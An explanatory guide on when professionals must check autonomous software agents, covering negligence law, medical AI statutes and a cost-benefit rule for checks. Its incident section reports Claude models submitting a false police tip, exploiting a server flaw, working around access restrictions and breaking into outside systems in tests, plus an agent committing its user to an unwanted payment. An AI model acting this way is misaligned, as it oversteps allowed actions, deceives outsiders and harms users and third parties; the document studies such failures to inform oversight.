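# Relying on autonomous software agents in professional work: when to check their actions and how systems should ask for confirmation

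## Why relying on an autonomous agent creates a duty to check it

An autonomous software agent is a program that chooses and takes actions to complete a task, without an instruction for each step. Clinics and offices now use agents to draft and file notes, prepare orders, renew prescriptions, and sort, alter or delete records. The professional who delegates this work is usually still responsible for it, and so must know when to check what the agent does.

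Suppose a doctor finishes a clinic visit and asks an agent to continue the patient's blood-pressure treatment. The agent reads the chart, picks a drug, dose and quantity, and prepares an order. While the order is only text on the doctor's screen, nothing outside the software has changed. Sending it to the pharmacy is an *action*, something an agent does that changes the world outside it. If the software holds the order until the doctor signs, the signature is a *prior approval*, a check the order must pass before the agent sends it.

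Every night, a records manager has an agent delete files on a shared drive that are past their retention date, the day until which the organisation must keep that type of file. Nobody approves the individual deletions. In the morning, the manager reads the list of deleted files, or picks fifty entries and compares them with the retention rules. This is *later review*, a check of every case or a sample after the action has taken effect. Whether the manager can then undo a mistake depends on the backup. A deletion is a *reversible action* if the manager can still restore the file fully, with little effort or expense, when they notice the mistake. Otherwise, the review can only identify what was lost.

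The doctor and the manager both *rely* on the agent, meaning that their own work or decision depends on it having acted correctly. The doctor tells the patient to collect the pills, and the manager tells an auditor that the drive is in order. A *duty to verify* is a legal or professional obligation to check the agent's action before or after it takes effect. People who rely on machines tend to check them poorly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Experimenters have measured this bias in clinicians. The doctor sees a tidy order with an ordinary dose and signs it, although a kidney test on the same screen shows that the dose is too high for this patient.

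### How an agent differs from an ordinary tool

Agents need more checking than conventional software such as spreadsheets, although both produce errors. *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (Heckman and Wobbrock, 1999) explained why at a time when the typical agent was a program that compared prices or sorted email. Conventional software waits for a person to press a key, and that person sees the result. An agent keeps working while its user is somewhere else, so nobody is there to take back control when something goes wrong. Someone therefore has to arrange and pay for the checking that a user of conventional software does just by being present.

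Agents also adapt. Many of those that Heckman and Wobbrock had in mind built up a model of their user's habits, so two identical copies would behave differently after some months with different people. Wobbrock (1998) added in a Stanford honours thesis, *The Law and Policy of Autonomous Software Agents*, that the outcome can depend even on the order in which an agent learned things. Today, an agent's behaviour can also change when a supplier replaces its underlying model or when it works from notes it saved earlier. If a doctor checked a hundred of an agent's orders in January and found them all correct, those checks are weaker evidence about its orders in June, because the agent may have changed since then.

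An agent can also repeat one mistake many times before anyone notices. A clerk who misreads a retention rule deletes a few folders before a colleague asks about them, but an agent applies the same misreading to every file the rule covers. If the drive holds 40,000 files and the rule covers 3 percent of them, the agent deletes 1,200 files overnight. An ordinary deletion script can do as much damage, but a colleague can read the script's rule before it runs, whereas an agent's interpretation of a rule may become visible only when it acts.

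Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In one of Heckman and Wobbrock's scenarios, a desktop agent removes old files and refuses any command to delete everything. An intruder installs a program that does the same thing under a different name, and the agent runs it because its designers blocked only the original command.

### How late an error can surface

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four groups of incidents involving some of its Claude models on real websites during tests and internal use. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own page-fetching tool.

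The form that drew public attention belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide that contained no description of a perpetrator, and it wrote in the tip form, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area".

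Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no one had forwarded it to investigators. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

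This was a test, and no professional was waiting for the result. A records manager who reads a list every morning would presumably have noticed sooner. We also can't tell from this incident how often agents go wrong, and Anthropic describes the real-world impact of such cases as minimal. The incident does show how long a logged action can go unnoticed. The action was recorded from the first night in the logs of a company whose business is building these models, but nobody read the record for ten weeks. The log could serve as a check only once someone read it. The harm stayed small because of a spam mark on the receiving side, which Anthropic had no part in.

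A search for errors can still miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but the search skipped the set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January 2026. Staff came upon that set only in August, while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as severe. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that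 its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Why "the computer did it" failed as a defence

Courts dealt with misplaced reliance on computers long before anyone sold autonomous agents. In Wobbrock's account of *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Swarens* (1969), a man had bought a car on credit from Ford, and the lender's computer records showed him behind on his payments. He showed the collectors his payment cheques, but they took the car anyway. Ford blamed the computer. The court awarded him the value of the car, plus punitive damages to punish Ford's conduct. It held that "trust in the infallibility of a computer is hardly a defense" when the chance to avoid the error had been so obvious and had come up repeatedly.

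There are two explanations of why this defence fails, and only one applies to agents. The first is that computers do not make mistakes. They follow instructions, so every error comes from a faulty program, wrong data or a person who failed to monitor the system. Heckman and Wobbrock give this as the rationale, and cite *Walters v. First Tennessee Bank*, a 1988 federal appeals case, to show that the defence has not succeeded. But Wobbrock's thesis already raises the objection that an agent can cause an error that does not follow from any direct instruction by its user, and that courts should therefore be careful about blaming every malfunction on human folly.

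The court gave the second explanation, which does not depend on how computers work. Ford's collectors relied on the computer record even though they had better evidence in front of them. It would have made no difference whether a clerk's typing error, a program fault or an agent's odd interpretation had corrupted the record. The doctor who signs the order with the kidney result on the screen is in the same position as the collectors.

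Read strictly, *Swarens* supports only a narrow duty, because the customer had pointed out the error more than once. When an agent wrongly deletes a file, no customer is there to object, and the manager learns of the mistake only when someone needs the file, perhaps years later. Wobbrock quotes a broader position from a 1991 handbook of computer law by James Vergari and Virginia Shue, who wrote that a growing number of courts were treating over-reliance on data processing as a possible source of negligence liability, whatever had caused the error. The broader position makes more sense for agents. Otherwise the law would reward managers for avoiding knowledge of errors, since one who never looked at the list of deletions would be in a better position in court than one who looked and missed something.

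Wobbrock points out that an agent cannot be a defendant, so any liability for a loss falls on the people who designed, sold or used it.

### The rules Heckman and Wobbrock proposed

Heckman and Wobbrock first presented their paper, which they addressed to designers, at a 1998 conference on autonomous agents. Their argument starts from negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. One common test of reasonable care weighs the probability and gravity of an injury against the burden of preventing it. They quote Vergari and Shue's statement that "total reliance on computers probably does not constitute an exercise of reasonable care". The "probably" matters because this was the judgement of two legal writers, not a court's ruling. The statement excludes relying on an agent without any check but leaves open how much checking is enough, which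 statutes and professional rules have since begun to specify.

An agent should not make the final decision on anything crucial. Its users should accept its decisions only after rigorous tests of its competence, and they must be able to understand what it can do and how it will decide. If they cannot, Heckman and Wobbrock expect the law to hold the designer responsible. The user's conduct also affects liability. In their example, a user ignores a written warning, installs the agent and loses a hard drive. If a court finds the user 90 percent at fault, most American states would let that user recover either a tenth of the damage or nothing from the designer. A clinic that signs orders without reading them, against the supplier's instructions, should expect a similar argument when it tries to recover its losses from the supplier.

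They also want agents to act no faster than people can reasonably supervise, even if that means running them below full speed. Taken literally, this rule would leave little point in having the deletion agent, because a manager who spent five seconds on each of 40,000 files would need about 55 hours. The rule makes more sense as a limit on how far an agent may get ahead of the people who can still correct it. If deleted files stay recoverable for a month, the agent may work through the drive in a night, and the manager has a month to find the mistake. A prescription leaves far less time for correction, because the patient may take the first pill that evening.

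These two texts describe early forms of some safeguards now in use. Wobbrock wanted users to be able to audit an agent's history, so that they could trace its actions and undo any that were unwarranted. The present term is *audit trail*, a log, protected from alteration, of what the agent did, on what authority, and who checked it. He also proposed that agents under test should suggest actions without being able to carry them out, and that users should be able to cancel an agent's purchase. The joint paper describes an agent that stops at a protected site and continues only when its user supplies the password. This is close to a *confirmation request*, a message asking a person to allow or refuse a specific action. The paper recognizes that asking at every site is impractical for an agent that visits many. Its concern was the interruption, but another problem is *approval fatigue*, the decline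 in attention when a person has to answer many such requests, most of them harmless.

### Clear and fuzzy standards

Heckman and Wobbrock decide which decisions an agent may make alone by using a distinction from the philosopher James Moor, who asked in a 1979 article whether there are decisions computers should never make. A person or machine can apply a clear standard using only objective facts. Their example is a rule to shut off the power if the speed exceeds 120 kilometres per hour. A fuzzy standard also requires justifications, as in buying a fabric if it will look attractive. On this view, agents may decide under clear standards but should not decide under fuzzy ones, because they cannot supply the justifications, and no machine should ever decide basic goals and values.

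Wobbrock's thesis explains the distinction between clear and fuzzy standards a little differently. A standard is clear if a reviewer can mark the decision right or wrong, however hard it was to make. His example is betting on a horse. Nobody can work out the winner from the facts beforehand, but after the race everyone knows which bet was right. Choosing a career is fuzzy because nobody can mark the choice right or wrong.

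Both invented cases involve clear decisions and fuzzy ones. Whether a dose exceeds the permitted maximum is clear, and so is whether a file's retention date has passed, provided the file carries the correct type. Whether a drug suits a frail patient who already takes six others is fuzzy, and so is whether an old email bears on a dispute that may end in court. If it does, the organisation should keep the email regardless of its date.

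The distinction between fuzzy decisions and those with clear standards is now a much weaker guide to what agents can do. Agents handle many fuzzy decisions well, although Heckman and Wobbrock thought they could not produce the justifications such decisions need. They summarise consultations, judge which messages are urgent or sort documents by relevance, and give reasons that a specialist would accept. Clear standards also offer less protection against error than the distinction implies. An agent with a clear rule for deleting files will still delete thousands of the wrong ones if it reads the wrong date field.

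The distinction holds up better as a rule about accountability. When the standard is clear, a reviewer can check the result against the facts, and it matters little who or what produced it. When the standard is fuzzy, two competent doctors may disagree, and the patient can ask that a person weigh the reasons and answer for the choice. An agent can give good reasons, but it cannot lose a licence, pay damages or appear as a defendant. Nobody is accountable for its reasons until a professional adopts them, which a doctor cannot properly do without reading them.

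## Finding out what law and professional rules require

A duty to check an agent's action can come from a statute, a licensing board, an employer's policy or a contract. Negligence law also applies, even where no rule covers software. Anyone working out who must check what, and when, should start with negligence law and then look for explicit rules that make the duty stricter or more specific.

### Negligence and the standard of care

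A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove *duty*, *breach*, *causation* and *harm*. In the case of the blood-pressure order, the doctor owes a duty of care because the patient is in treatment. Signing without looking at the kidney result is a breach if a competent doctor would have looked. The breach causes the injury if looking would have led to a lower dose, and the harm is the damage the drug does. If the pharmacist notices the dose and rings the clinic in time to prevent harm, the patient has no claim, though a licensing board may still look into how the doctor signs orders.

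A professional who fails to check something is liable for an injury only if that failure caused it. If the laboratory had filed another patient's normal result in the chart, reading it would not have shown that the dose was too high. The doctor would still have been careless not to read it, but that carelessness would not have caused the injury.

To decide whether a doctor breached the duty of care, a court compares the doctor with a reasonably competent practitioner of the same specialty in the same circumstances. The care that practitioner would give is the *standard of care*, and expert witnesses usually testify about what it requires. In most trades, a defendant who followed common practice can still lose, because a whole trade can be careless, but American courts have traditionally given more weight to the customs of physicians. What doctors generally do with the notes and orders an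 agent gives them, which is not yet settled, will therefore influence what the law requires of each doctor. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raised the possibility that the standard will come to include using AI, in which case a doctor might also have to justify not using it.

In *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), the health-care lawyer Dan Silverboard names the two biggest liability risks of medical AI. The first is that few suppliers have a long record of validation testing and compliance with privacy law, because most investment goes to start-ups. The second is that clinicians may sign whatever the program recommends, or approve an automatically written note without checking that it matches the visit. Silverboard advises doctors to record whether they used AI, whether they followed it and why.

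Rejecting an agent's output can also carry legal risk. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, training slides from an American provider of malpractice insurance for nurses, includes a clinician's failure to follow correct output among the errors that can lead to a claim. A doctor who rejects a correct dose warning needs a reason just as much as one who accepts a wrong dose.

The legal position is less uniform for the records manager, who has no patient. The manager owes the employer competent work under the employment contract, while the organisation owes duties to regulators, courts and the people whose data it holds. If the agent deletes something it should have kept, outsiders will usually bring any claim against the organisation. The manager's own liability is mostly to the employer, so the employer's written policy on checking deletions matters a great deal.

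### Why a clinician cannot hand the duty to a supplier

The doctor's duty comes from the relationship with the patient, who did not choose the software and has no contract with its supplier. A contract between the clinic and the supplier can settle which of them pays for an injury, but it cannot remove the patient's claim against the doctor. Often it does not shift the cost to the supplier either, since many supplier contracts, according to Silverboard, require a physician to sign off on the output and broadly disclaim liability. A supplier could still be liable for a wholly deficient program, such as one trained on false data.

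Silverboard told Shryock that statutes or medical boards in several states make the professional ultimately responsible for approving or rejecting an AI recommendation. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework from the American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' organisation, likewise holds that physicians exercise judgement, provide oversight and remain accountable as the technology becomes more capable.

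Under an older rule in drug law, a manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing physician has usually met its duty to warn the patient too, because the physician stands between them. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on who should pay when agents cause harm, Yao (2026) extends this idea to software. Clinicians are responsible for verifying an output if the supplier has told them how uncertain it is, where it came from and what the system is for. A supplier that withholds this information has a much weaker claim to the same protection.

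California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The statute confirms for AI what the *Swarens* court held about a lender's computer, but it does not create a duty to check any particular action.

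Professionals can be responsible for every item without having to check each one. A clinic vouches for the accuracy of each claim it sends to an insurer, and Silverboard sees no excuse for the clinic if an agent chose a billing code for more work than the doctor did. Yet he recommends periodic auditing for billing, which is a form of later review. For clinical notes, by contrast, he says the provider has to ensure that the record is accurate.

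### Reading an explicit rule

To apply a written rule, a reader needs to know who must act, what the action covers, when it must happen, whether the rule is in force, and what its verb requires. To *review* a medical note means at least to read it. To *verify* it means to compare it with something independent, such as a recording or the doctor's own memory of the visit. To *decide* means to reach the conclusion oneself, treating the agent's output as one thing to consider. Statutes seldom define these words, and commentators often use them interchangeably.

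The rules below come from two American states, the European Union, Australia's regulator of health practitioners (Ahpra), and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The Joint Commission wrote its guidance with an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI).

| Rule | Who must act | Verb | Scope | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 | Health practitioner | Review | Records created with AI, when the practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes | In force since 1 September 2025 |
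| California SB 1120 | Physician or other competent licensed professional | Decide | Health insurers' findings that care is not medically necessary | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| California SB 903 | Licensed professional | Review and approve | Five uses of AI in psychotherapy | Passed the legislature; the governor had until 30 September 2026 to act |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, meaning the developer | Design for effective oversight | High-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
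| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer, meaning the organisation using the system | Assign oversight; monitor | High-risk AI systems | Same dates |
| Ahpra guidance | Registered practitioner | Check | Accuracy and relevance of AI-generated records | Guidance, not statute |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Hospitals and other care organisations | Monitor | Quality and safety of AI tools in use | Voluntary, September 2025 |

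The Texas statute shows why the original wording matters. Silverboard describes it as requiring providers who record visits with AI to verify accuracy. The statute uses the word "reviews" and refers practitioners to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records for how to do this. The duty is also part of a provision on using AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations, so a doctor whose software only transcribes visits might argue that the provision does not apply. That argument would be a poor one to rely on, since the standard of care requires an accurate record anyway.

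California's SB 1120 goes furthest, because it requires a person to make certain decisions rather than check the software's. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. An employee who clicks through a queue of denials prepared by the software does not meet that requirement. Insurers may still automate approvals. The legislature required a human decision where a mistake would leave a patient without care, and accepted that an automated approval might cost an insurer money.

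SB 903 is the clearest example of prior approval in the group. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) explains, without a licensed professional's review and approval an AI may not:

- decide on a patient's therapy
- hold therapeutic conversations with patients
- produce a diagnosis, an assessment, a treatment plan or a recommendation
- infer someone's emotions or state of mind
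- screen patients or sort them by urgency

Software may add up the answers to a standard questionnaire and pass the total to a professional, but it may not interpret the total as a sign of how ill the person is or how urgent the case is. This rule is close to Heckman and Wobbrock's distinction between clear and fuzzy standards. As an exception, an AI may talk with patients on its own if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised it for that use and it complies with federal privacy law. Even then, it may not make the therapeutic decision.

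A California practice should check the status of SB 903 in the legislature's online bill history before relying on it. If the governor neither signs nor vetoes a bill by the deadline, it becomes law without a signature, so the bill may have become law even if there was no signing ceremony.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between a system's developer and its deployer. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article requires a person to check every output. The Act comes closest for remote biometric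 identification, where two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties, which were due to apply from August of that year. The duties cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. That class includes many AI medical devices, as well as software that helps decide who is eligible for public health benefits. An agent that only drafts notes or sorts an office's files will often fall outside it.

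Ahpra's guidance is for individual practitioners. It makes them responsible for checking the accuracy and relevance of records created by generative AI, even if the national device regulator has approved the tool. The guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI is for institutions. They want hospitals to set up governance for their AI tools, monitor the tools' quality after installation, train staff and report safety events. Their guidance does not specify how carefully a doctor should read a note. Although it is voluntary, a hospital may still face questions about it in court, because such guidance can serve as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

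The rule for lawyers is more flexible than any of these. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, requires lawyers to independently verify or review AI output to a degree appropriate to the tool and the task.

### Guidance written for agents

Most of these texts assume that software produces an output and a person then acts on it, but the American Medical Association's framework of October 2026 addresses agents that act themselves. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that the framework's starting principle is that an agent may perform clinical functions only if there is evidence for its performance and the performance stays high. The framework then sets out four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations it may perform them, and who is accountable for what it does. These are useful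 questions for a clinic to answer in writing before it switches an agent on, but the framework isn't binding by itself because the association is not a regulator.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, offer a more precise vocabulary in the form of five levels of autonomy:

- **A0:** the software provides information.
- **A1:** it advises.
- **A2:** it prepares an action that it can carry out once a person confirms.
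- **A3:** it acts within set limits without confirmation of each case.
- **A4:** it manages care and adapts as it goes.

At A2, Liu and Liu would require "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" before the action takes effect. A doctor who lets an order go through by not objecting has not authorised it explicitly. One who signs without seeing the kidney result is not informed, and one who approves thirty renewals with a single click has not considered each case. At A3 nobody gives such authorisation, so the clinic needs evidence from its own setting that the agent is safe enough without it. Liu and Liu present this as a proposal, and others still have to test its cost and effect on care. Their examples illustrate how to classify a system but do not establish that any system is reliable.

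They assign a level to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, not to a product. The same agent can be at A1 when it suggests a drug and at A2 when it prepares the order. A system can also cross a boundary during a conversation. Nonalgorithmic cites an FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices, which notes that a conversation may begin by informing a patient and end by directing them. A regulator can also deliberately permit action at A3, as Utah has done in a pilot for renewing prescriptions. Without such permission, a clinic that lets an agent issue unsigned prescriptions has to find a legal basis, because prescribing law generally assumes a licensed prescriber.

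### A statute that rewards a chance to correct

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted. Section 10 covers mistakes a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. The Act defines an electronic agent broadly, as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step, so the term includes the software behind an ordinary online shop.

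A patient who means to order one box of test strips from an online pharmacy but types 11 may cancel the order if the pharmacy's system gave no way to prevent or correct the mistake. The patient must promptly tell the pharmacy about the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. If the system displayed the order and asked the patient to confirm 11 boxes, the section gives no right to cancel. The ordinary law of mistake still applies, but it is harder to use. Businesses cannot use their terms and conditions to remove the section's protection. Adding a confirmation step costs a seller almost nothing and makes its automated sales more likely to be final.

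The section helps much less when a person's own agent makes the mistake, because it covers errors by an individual. Elsewhere, the Act provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of it at the time. If a clinic's purchasing agent orders a thousand boxes by mistake from a distributor's agent, the clinic probably has a contract for a thousand boxes. To get out of it, the clinic would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake or on the distributor's goodwill.

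Yao discusses a case that shows how this kind of loss happens. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Even if American law had governed the deal, section 10's rule on individual errors would not have helped him, because his own agent had exceeded what he wanted and he had made no slip in dealing with someone else's system. A request for confirmation before any payment would have stopped the agent.

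### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on unchecked AI output, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), concerns text rather than an agent's action. Lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The New York court sanctioned them for submitting the opinions and for continuing to defend them after others had questioned whether the opinions existed. The second failing resembles that of Ford's collectors, who also had good evidence that something was wrong.

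In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Another page of the airline's website had the correct information, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have checked one part of the site against another. The duty to verify thus depends on a person's role, and here it fell to the airline, which was in a position to test its chatbot.

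Courts have also ruled on actions taken by automated systems. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a car policy that its computer had mistakenly reinstated after an accident. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to reverse sales that trading programs had made at about 250 times the market price. Nobody was watching when the sales went through, and the exchange noticed and reversed them the next day. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked mainly at what the programmer had known and intended, because the programs had no knowledge of their own.

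The insurer and the exchange lost because they, or traders using the exchange, had set a system running and other people had dealt with it in good faith. Review came too late to undo the result. But *Quoine* concerned programs that followed fixed rules, and its focus on the programmer is hard to apply to an agent whose developer cannot predict each step. None of these decisions concerns a professional who let an AI agent act on a patient or a record and failed to check its actions.

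### Does the duty blame the wrong person?

The main objection to a duty to check everything is that it puts the blame on people who lack the time or information to catch errors. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day and needs three minutes to check each note properly would spend 75 minutes a day checking. If the clinic bought the software to save that time, it may well not set aside those 75 minutes. The doctor's signature then protects the supplier and the clinic more than the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

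TechNet, a technology trade group, made a related complaint that SB 903 would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools when behavioural health workers are scarce. The blog Nonalgorithmic replies with an example from Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, who says a counselling agent may help people who use it in moderation but harm someone who uses it for more than 12 hours a day. The blog argues that only a clinician can tell these users apart. The example is weak because software can easily count hours. A better reason for involving clinicians is that they can find out why someone is talking to a machine all day and are answerable for what happens next. Both arguments depend on clinicians having time to look at each case.

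Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection, which partly answers the objection. NSO treats the opportunity to catch an error as a separate factor in legal risk, which depends on how tightly the tool is coupled to what follows, how urgent the situation is and what the circumstances allowed. A nurse with seconds to act on an alarm has less opportunity to catch an error than a doctor signing notes at the end of the day. A statute that requires review of *all* AI-created records leaves less room for such distinctions, and a licensing board can enforce it even when nobody is harmed.

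Sharing the liability is a more complete reply. At the end of October 2026, the American Medical Association published a second framework, on liability for clinical AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets the indemnification clauses in suppliers' contracts, by which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. The association represents physicians, who would benefit from that division, but California legislators moved in the same direction. Under both SB 903 and AB 2575, a companion bill with the same deadline, an employer that requires staff to use a tool is responsible for how it is deployed.

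Clinics can seek protections by contract without waiting for legislation. NSO advises buyers to negotiate for indemnification by the supplier, adequate insurance held by the developer, an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use will not apply, and information that supports monitoring. The information may be the most valuable of these to the person who does the checking. AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* sets out a policy with the same aim, that physicians should have enough information to make sound decisions with these tools. This may include how strong the medical evidence is and where the data came from.

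### Dividing liability by looking at the log

Yao proposes a method for courts to divide blame. A court would use the log of what the user asked, what the agent did and what anyone approved to find the harmful step. It would then ask four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of subgoals and actions connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Was it a high-risk step taken without confirmation, such as one that was irreversible, affected other people or had legal consequences?

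Yao matches the answers to existing legal doctrines. If the user set the goal and the agent chose a harmful way to reach it, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer who left the agent free to choose high-risk methods should then be liable for them. On this view, a user who asks an agent to get a speaking slot at Davos has not authorised a five-figure payment, but would share the fault if they had knowingly given the agent general authority to pay.

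If the agent advises and a professional carries out the advice, the professional has to "cross-examine" it as they would a human consultant's advice, by using independent judgement, spotting obvious errors and asking when something is unclear. What a court can expect of them depends on what they could see. A professional who ignored uncertainty and sources shown on the screen bears a share of the fault. The developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the system presented a guess as established fact. The doctor who had the kidney result on the screen would therefore bear some of the fault. If the agent had instead used an outdated kidney result and displayed only "dose checked against kidney function", much of the blame would move to its developer.

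An agent may also start to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. For this case, Yao applies by analogy the rule that an employer is not liable for an employee who abandons the job for a personal errand. Yao concludes that the user is no longer liable and the developer becomes strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

In return, developers would have to meet a standard of care with four parts. The agent must describe a high-risk action and obtain confirmation before carrying it out. It must show its sources and its uncertainty. During long tasks, it must periodically check that it is still pursuing what the user wants. The developer or deployer must keep an audit trail, and if the company that controlled the trail cannot produce all of it, a court may assume the missing part would have counted against the company. A user may knowingly switch to an autonomous mode and take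 on more of the risk, but Yao would not let general permission to send replies cover a defamatory reply.

This answers the objection better than a general call to share responsibility, because it links blame to what each party could see and control. But it fits professionals imperfectly, because the contractor and employee rules determine when one person is liable for *someone else's* carelessness. A doctor who signs an order without reading it has been careless personally, regardless of how independent the agent is found to be. Similarly, an employer can still be liable for poor supervision when an employee runs off on a personal errand.

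The contractor comparison also gives users an incentive to be vague, because a user who gives vague instructions controls less of the method and so, on this reasoning, carries less of the liability. Yao's provision for shared fault when a user knowingly grants wide autonomy reduces the problem, but courts would have to apply it firmly. The paper proposes how courts should allocate fault, and Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against judicial outcomes. Yao also concedes that approval fatigue may set in, in which case a log of approvals would not prove that anyone had considered the requests.

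Other legal writers would largely stop requiring proof of fault and make developers strictly liable, or pay victims from compulsory insurance. That would help an injured patient who cannot obtain the log, and Yao accepts that such schemes work better when the liable party cannot pay. But insurance alone gives nobody a reason to build a confirmation step or read what it displays, unless the premium depends on doing so.

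## Deciding which actions to check and when

Statutes do not cover most of what an agent does, so the clinic or office has to decide how much to check the agent's actions. It can require prior approval, review every action or a sample afterwards, or skip individual checks and wait for complaints or the audit trail to reveal mistakes. It has to decide this separately for each kind of action, because the same agent may send prescriptions and text patients reminders.

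### When a check is worth its cost

A check costs something every time but helps only when the action is wrong. Its value depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *s*, the *catch rate*, or share of wrong actions that the check detects
- *H*, the harm if a wrong action goes through
- *k*, the cost of correcting a wrong action that the check has caught
- *c*, the cost of the check

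Without a check, the expected loss per action is *p* × *H*. With one, somebody pays *c* every time. If the action is wrong, the check catches it with probability *s* and the correction costs *k*. If the check misses it, the full harm follows. The expected loss with a check is therefore:

*c* + *p* × [*s* × *k* + (1 − *s*) × *H*]

The check is worth making if this is less than *p* × *H*, which simplifies to:

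*s* × *p* × (*H* − *k*) > *c*

Suppose an agent gets 2 percent of prescription renewals wrong and the doctor catches 60 percent of those errors when checking. If a wrong renewal does $5,000 of harm and correcting one before it goes out costs $20, checking a renewal saves an average of 0.6 × 0.02 × $4,980, or about $60, for $3 of the doctor's time. For an appointment reminder with the same error and catch rates, a harm of $30 and a correction cost of $5, the check saves only $0.30 and still costs $3. Putting a price on an injury is crude, but checking the renewal would still save about $12 if the harm were only $1,000.

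*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a simpler version of the rule, which it traces to a 1977 paper by Murphy, to decide when a possibly faulty answer should go to a reviewer. This version assumes that the reviewer catches every error and that corrections take no effort, so checking is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds *c*/*H*. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also accounts for errors that remain after review and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits fields with different consequences. The renewal and the reminder also need different thresholds. Checking the renewal is worthwhile if the agent errs more than about once in 1,000 times, but checking the reminder is worthwhile only if it errs more than once in five. A setting such as "ask a person whenever the agent is less than 95 percent sure" would therefore trigger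 too few checks of the renewal and too many of the reminder.

The cost of a check includes the delay to other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a queue and counts the extra waiting time that each minute of review adds for all the tasks behind it. Valuing a minute of a doctor's time at three dollars may be fair on a quiet afternoon, but too low when twelve patients are waiting for results.

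A check that passes the test may still miss too many errors. In the renewal example, the doctor misses 40 percent of the wrong orders, which leaves an expected loss of $40 per renewal, so the clinic should compare this check with a more thorough one. If a $10 check that includes opening the laboratory results caught 90 percent of errors, it would cost $7 more per renewal but reduce the expected loss by about another $30.

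### Before the action or after it

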